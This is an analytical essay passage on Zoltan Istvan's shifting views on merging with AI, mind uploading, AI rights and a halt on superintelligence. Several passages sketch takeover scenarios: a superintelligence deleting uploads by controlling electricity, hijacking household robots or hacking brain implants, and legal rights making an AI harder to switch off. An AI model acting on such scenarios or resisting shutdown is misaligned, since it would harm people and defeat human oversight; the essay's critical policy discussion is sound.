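Gradual replacement is a better reply. In this thought experiment, surgeons replace Jake's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, while he stays awake and talks to them. There is never a second Jake, and his path through space and time is unbroken. Kurzweil adds that neurons already replace all their molecules within a month. If people survive that, it isn't obvious why they couldn't survive a change of material.

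*Should You Merge With A.I.?* (Schneider, 2019), a New York Times opinion piece set in an imaginary future, considers a product that moves a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Schneider thinks the slow pace doesn't make it safe. If people are essentially their brains, replacing a brain slowly destroys the person as surely as replacing it quickly. If they are essentially their memories and personality, a big enough change to those would end them too. And if chips can't support consciousness, the customer will gradually stop experiencing anything, perhaps while still telling friends that all is well. Attention and working memory, which handle about four things at once, are probably part of what makes us conscious, so customers might have to keep these slowest parts of their minds to stay conscious.

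Schneider also rejects the idea that the mind is software, because a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas minds exist in time and make things happen. This argument is less convincing, because a defender can say that a person is a *running* program, which is as concrete as the computer it runs on. But two computers running the same program contain two running programs, so on this view Jake and the android would still be two people.

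Even if gradual replacement works perfectly, the person at the end thinks exactly as before. Faster hardware might let her think a thousand times faster without changing her character. This is the strongest argument for uploading as a way to keep pace, because it would remove the limit that an implant leaves in place. But Istvan expects uploaded people to differ from us about as much as we differ from amoebas, and an amoeba that lived a thousand times faster would still be an amoeba. To become that different, uploaded people would have to rewrite their own minds. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) imagines adding one enhancement after another and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" Although a child survives the great changes of growing up, nobody would say that an amoeba had survived by becoming a human.

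Istvan has more or less conceded this. In 2015 he wrote that people in the singularity would still recognise themselves, their values, their memories and their purposes, because otherwise they wouldn't go through with it. But he later told Clarke that he would be "completely surprised" if "the entity Zoltan even continues in any real form". By his 2015 test, people should refuse to upload. Someone might still upload to bring a greater mind into the world, but that is a reason to create a successor, and talk of worthy successors depressed Istvan at the party in San Francisco.

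His other answer to death is what he calls quantum archaeology. A future AI would work out how every particle of a dead person had been arranged and print the person again, so even people killed by an AI could come back. A printed great-great-grandfather raises the same doubt as Jake's android. If Istvan is right about this, nobody has to merge with AI to survive, as long as a future AI chooses to rebuild those who didn't.

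### The Singularity Disparity

In the April 2015 column, Istvan applied his AI Imperative to uploading and concluded that a nation with the only superintelligence could also control who enters the singularity. He suggested that America might admit only Americans, or that a government might admit only the super-rich or senior party officials, and he asked what Vladimir Putin would do with such power. He compared this exclusivity to that of religions that admit only some people to heaven, and said religious exclusivity was the main reason he became an atheist at 18.

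Letting party officials decide who may upload would be worse than limiting access by price, because officials have a reason never to let in their opponents. If money is the only barrier, access may spread as the price falls, as it did with mobile phones. But the first human upload would be exclusive under any government, because *State of Brain Emulation 2025* uses $100 billion as the budget for a single human wiring map.

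Under Istvan's Singularity Disparity, rules about who may upload would be almost irrelevant. He claimed that the first person or group to merge will do "whatever is necessary" to limit the power and intelligence that others can gain by merging, because this guarantees their own existence indefinitely. He said he was describing what would probably happen, not defending it. The claim assumes that the first to merge will care more about their own safety than about anyone else. Many people wouldn't, and would want to bring at least their families. But a race to merge first favours people who badly want power, and one such winner would be enough to limit everyone else.

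If Istvan is right about the Disparity, it seriously weakens his case for merging. The first merged human, as he describes that person, would be the kind of being that merging was supposed to protect people from. That person would be safe but would work to keep everyone else from merging, so humanity could not follow Istvan's advice together. Everyone else would remain in the danger they were trying to escape, with less chance of escaping it.

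His answer was that there may be many singularities. Within days or hours, he thought, the uploaded would turn into some form of energy, "perhaps into a trillion minds on a million Earths", and would hardly care about what they had left behind. Other nations could follow later, so he saw little wrong with one nation going first. (In 2024 he returned to the idea of vast numbers of uploads, this time as protection against AI.) But others can follow only if the first group lets them, and the Disparity implies that it won't. The uploaded might well ignore farmers and fishermen, but they would have good reason to watch a laboratory that was about to produce their equals.

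Istvan admitted that many singularities would not solve the problem. He asked how people on Earth would protect themselves if someone in the singularity decided to destroy or enslave them, and wrote, "There’s no easy answer to this". The question made him "frown upon the singularity idea", as he did upon an all-powerful God, because he didn't like anyone having that much power over others.

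## How his position moved from merging to defence and a halt

In 2015, Istvan worried about the power that merged humans might have over everyone else. By his years at Oxford, he worried more about superintelligence itself, and he proposed winning its favour. In his Newsweek article *Why Giving Rights to Robots Might One Day Save Humans*, probably from early 2023, he wrote that a superintelligence could be thousands of times more powerful than people by the end of the century. He therefore thought people should prepare to give robots rights, kindness and support once robots begin to rival human intelligence.

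He modelled the argument on Pascal's wager, which holds that believing in God is a sensible bet because the possible reward is so large. A superintelligence might be grateful to makers who had treated it well and protect them, or even give them "superpowers or eternal happiness", but it might take revenge if they had treated it badly. Istvan also drew on Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people for not having helped to create it. He later told Shapira that he had written part of his thesis about it.

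Istvan now doubted merging, along with several other options. When his Cato Unbound essay came out, Istvan (2018) had shared a summary saying that humanity had "only one viable option", merging, if technology stayed on its path. In the robot rights essay, he wrote that people might upload their minds into an early AI and guide it towards kindness, but that this might fail and might make the AI "feel violated". He rejected doing nothing, because an AI might resent the damage people do to the planet. He thought development was unlikely to stop, because the appetite for wealth and power that led to nuclear weapons was also driving AI.

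The lawyer and commentator Wesley Smith objected to the essay's mention of women's suffrage and racial injustice. Smith (2025) argued in *Robots Should Not Have “Rights”* that those injustices were wrong because they treated inherent equals as unequal. That may be a good reply to people who think robots deserve rights, but Istvan had said his reason had nothing to do with what robots deserve.

The wager has a more serious problem, which it shares with Pascal's. A bet on a superintelligence depends on what it will want, just as a bet on God depends on which god exists. The basilisk would reward people who hurried to build it. Another AI might reward those who had delayed it until they could build it properly, and a third might not care about the past at all. If nobody can tell which of these is likeliest, the wager can't help anyone decide what to do. Gratitude is also a habit of social animals,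 and Istvan himself had doubted in 2014 that human values would last in a machine. If he was right, being kind to AI would not protect people, while giving a robot a legal right to exist would make it harder to switch off.

### Protecting the brain from AI

Istvan was still interested in joining people to machines in October 2023, when Newsweek published his essay *Creating Sapient Technology and Cyborg Rights Should Happen Soon*. But in April 2024 he argued in another Newsweek essay that AI had spoiled the appeal of brain implants, which he had recommended in 2017 and 2018 as a way to keep up with machines. He still expected people to be able to replace their phones with chips in their heads by 2050, but he also expected AI to be part of nearly all technology, including implants, within a decade. He thought most people without an urgent medical need would then refuse an implant, because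 they wouldn't want a superintelligence to know their every thought, or perhaps to hack and control their minds.

He wrote that it would make "most sense" to limit AI until people could use brain technology to merge with it more safely, "hopefully as something like equals". But by 2024 he thought rivalry ruled this out, because China or Russia might develop a superintelligence before the democracies did. He had used the same reasoning in his AI Imperative in 2015, but then as a reason for America to go first. So he turned to defence, and suggested that engineers work on protecting brains instead of connecting them to the internet.

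One suggestion was to put a Faraday cage, a conductive shell that blocks radio signals, around the brain, and to add encryption that keeps changing at random. The cage would do little for a person without an implant, since nobody knows how to read or plant thoughts by radio in a brain that lacks one, and it would block the wireless link that makes an implant useful. Encryption is more practical, and any implant ought to have it, because it stops outsiders from reading or forging the signals. But it can't hide those signals from the AI that decodes them, which needs the key. Neither measure would stop an AI from taking people's land and electricity.

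Istvan took another idea from the Netflix series *3 Body Problem*, which compares humans to bugs. He suggested that people would make so many uploads of themselves, "trillions upon trillions", that an AI could never get rid of them all. But bugs are hard to exterminate because they live everywhere and feed themselves, whereas uploads would live in data centres. Even if an upload is the same person, an AI that controlled the electricity could switch them all off together. At 20 watts each, about what a brain uses, one trillion uploads would use 20 terawatts, roughly the rate at which humanity now consumes energy of every kind. An AI that wanted resources would have a strong motive to delete them, so a few well-hidden copies would probably be safer.

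His remaining proposal was to link human minds directly, without AI, in the hope that a billion of them together could stay as intelligent as a superintelligence. This is the most interesting of his defences, because groups already do things that no member could do alone, such as building an airliner. But they do it by dividing the work, and some problems can't be divided up. Each linked brain would still work at about 10 bits per second, and someone would have to combine the results. Keeping AI out would also be difficult, since Istvan expects AI to dominate brain technology and today's implants already rely on trained software to interpret their signals. He admitted that an AI might corrupt the link, and that he didn't know whether any of his defences would work over the next hundred years.

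### The call for a halt

A year later, on 10 April 2025, Istvan debated the argument in San Francisco with Ben Goertzel, an optimistic AI researcher, according to *News & Events* (2025) from Istvan's campaign. Goertzel has spent decades promoting research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. His *Superintelligence* (2015) examined the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for regulating advanced AI heavily and perhaps restricting it to a few government-approved researchers. Istvan later studied under Bostrom at Oxford, and told Shapira that he had been an optimist about AI until then.

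After the debate, Istvan reportedly wrote that halting superintelligence should be the top priority. He was certainly calling for a halt by 13 February 2026, when Shapira released their interview. Istvan said that, if elected, he would examine every possible way of preventing superintelligence, if only temporarily. He compared superintelligence to powerful aliens whom nobody would invite to Earth, and said people should not create a superintelligence until they could fully merge with it or control it in some way that improved their chances of survival.

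The comparison is a good reminder that an impressive visitor isn't necessarily safe, but it leaves out competition between countries. If the first country to invite the aliens might receive their technology, its rivals would want to invite them sooner. Some people would also invite them. In 1974, astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico beamed a radio message towards a distant star cluster, and a few enthusiasts want to send more.

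Istvan told Shapira that many guests at the San Francisco party where he met the bunker builders felt a moral duty to create superintelligence as the next step in evolution. Daniel Faggella, who promotes the idea of a "worthy successor" to humanity, argues that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that AI might carry it much further than people can. Istvan replied that he wanted himself, his family and his society to live indefinitely, and that a 50% chance of losing them was too high. He explained what he wanted but gave the guests no reason to want the same. Someone who cared more about future machine minds than about living people could agree with his estimate and still choose to build superintelligence.

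The futurist David Wood gave a better answer after hearing a related argument at an AI conference in 2024. People there suggested that it might be unethical to prevent sentient AIs from existing, since we can already imagine them. In *Our moral obligation toward future sentient AIs?*, Wood (2024) called this a sleight of hand. He concluded that nobody has a duty to create beings that have not yet been conceived, and that creating them is not more important than keeping existing people safe. Even those who disagree have little reason to hurry, because a delay of a few decades hardly matters to minds that might last for billions of years.

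The appeal to evolution is even weaker. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* objects that helping to cause our own extinction makes little sense in evolutionary terms. Natural selection explains why some organisms leave more descendants than others, but it doesn't create duties. Even if it did, those duties would be unlikely to include letting something else replace one's children.

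Goertzel's case doesn't depend on any such duty, because he expects people to benefit. Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, describes Goertzel's position as "decentralized acceleration", which means building AGI quickly and spreading the work among many groups. This is a reasonable answer to the danger Istvan described in 2015, that one government would own the only superintelligence, but not to his later fear that a superintelligence would have dangerous aims of its own. If each builder has some chance of losing control, adding builders makes it more likely that at least one will. The safety of Goertzel's plan therefore depends on how justified his optimism about the machines is.

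### Whether a halt could work

Istvan has come to want AI development stopped, but he still largely doubts that it can be. In 2015 he wrote that stopping a technology had never really worked. In 2026 he told Shapira that he "totally" supported a treaty and a pause button (hardware that would let a central authority stop AI development), but he called them unrealistic because world leaders were so egotistical. Shapira answered that the same kinds of leaders had avoided nuclear war because they didn't want to die.

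TIME's *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) cites a more hopeful precedent, the agreement that stopped the ozone hole from growing. It shows that governments can act quickly on a scientific warning, but manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and no army needed them. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Istvan is right that countries didn't stop building them, but treaties and pressure have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, though many more could have built the weapons. The world has so far survived nine nuclear powers, but a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one builder evaded it.

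The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, later defended a ban against the policy analyst Dean Ball in a debate hosted by Shapira. Critics of a ban can fairly ask how scientists would agree that a machine was safe before anyone had built it. They could test weaker systems, but a stronger one might behave differently. The ban could therefore become permanent, or officials might relax the condition as soon as the weaker systems looked well behaved.

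The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent it for ever but could postpone it that long by slowing research. A fixed date is easier to negotiate than a condition such as scientific agreement, because each government knows how long it is going without superintelligence. The delay would still need enforcement. Inspectors would have to find the large data centres, in China as well as America, check what their chips were doing, and tighten the limits as better methods let developers do more with less hardware. Watching a few American companies would not be enough, because the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones.

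Governments do have a selfish reason to accept all this, which is a better basis for a treaty than asking leaders to be less egotistical. Greenberg (2026), in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, raises the unprecedented power a superintelligence would give whoever controlled it. Every government would like that power but should also fear a rival having it, and a government that doubted it would get it first might prefer that nobody did.

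Istvan wants to halt only superintelligence, which would make such a treaty harder to enforce. He told Shapira that he was "not stopping AI in any way" and that America needed to win the AI race against China. But the chips and methods that produce a better AI office assistant also bring superintelligence closer, so neither country could easily tell whether the other was keeping its promise.

He expects that stopping superintelligence will take a top-down world government, and that this will almost certainly not come about peacefully. In 2015 he thought there was too little time to form a world government that could build a superintelligence, and there is even less time now to form one that could prevent it.

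### What he told voters

Istvan announced his run for governor of California on 29 April 2025, less than three weeks after the debate. The next day, in *Why I'm Running for Governor of California*, he said he wanted to save the state and the country from the dangers of AI. On his campaign's *Issues* page, however, the danger he described was unemployment. He promised a universal basic income, a working week of one or two days, and at least one humanoid robot in every home within four years to cook, clean and go to work for people. The page didn't call for a halt to superintelligence.

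Istvan told Shapira that he had begun with a "much more focused doomsday message", found that nobody wanted to hear it, and switched to basic income and the space industry. He said that talking about superintelligence lost votes, and that people worried about rent looked at him "like some freak". He planned to make the survival of humanity a top priority once he was in office. Shapira called this plan a bit of a Trojan horse and urged him to try raising the subject with voters one crowd at a time.

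The plan was less than frank, and it also had a practical weakness. A treaty on superintelligence would require voters to give up some of the wealth that AI might bring, and a governor who had won by promising them that wealth would have had no mandate for it. The robots also conflicted with his fears. California has more than 13 million households, so a hostile AI that took control of his robots would have millions of bodies inside people's homes. Istvan ended his campaign before the June 2026 primary and never got the chance to reveal what he called "the real Zoltan".

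### Merging after the halt

Istvan still expects people to merge with machines. He told Shapira in February 2026 that merging "was my great transhuman dream", which sounds as if he had given it up, but he went on to predict that people would have chips connecting them to AI all the time within 10 to 25 years. He even thought that downloading a book into the brain was "literally" 24 months away, though no implant can yet put a sentence there.

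He has changed the order of his plan more than its goal, and now puts a halt before merging. In April 2024 he had already called this order the sensible course, but he thought rivalry made it impossible. His clearest reversal is on the AI race. In April 2015 he wrote that nations should do all they could to develop AI, but he now wants them to agree not to develop the most powerful kind.

His own forecasts explain why he now puts defence and a halt before merging. In 2015 he expected superintelligence and uploading at about the same time, so people had a fair chance of merging in time. In 2026 he thought a superintelligence might cause massive disruption in three to eight years, while implants that constantly connect people to AI were 10 to 25 years away. On those figures the implants would arrive two to 22 years too late, and a halt would have to delay superintelligence by that long. A delay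 until 2040 might be long enough for implants if he is right about them, but probably not for uploading.

Waiting is especially hard for transhumanists, because Istvan thinks a superintelligence would probably know how to extend human life indefinitely, and people will die of old age before it arrives. He is 53, and an American man of that age has roughly a one-in-seven chance of dying before 2040. If waiting until then cut the risk of catastrophe from his estimate of 50% to 25%, it would still improve his own chances of survival, but it would greatly reduce those of a man of 85.

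Istvan hasn't explained how anyone would know when to end the halt. Nobody can test whether merging with a superintelligence is safe until one exists. People could merge with weaker AI and let the two grow together, which would fit his 2015 definition of the singularity. But each step would make the machine part more capable, and at some point the merged system would be the superintelligence that the halt was supposed to prevent.
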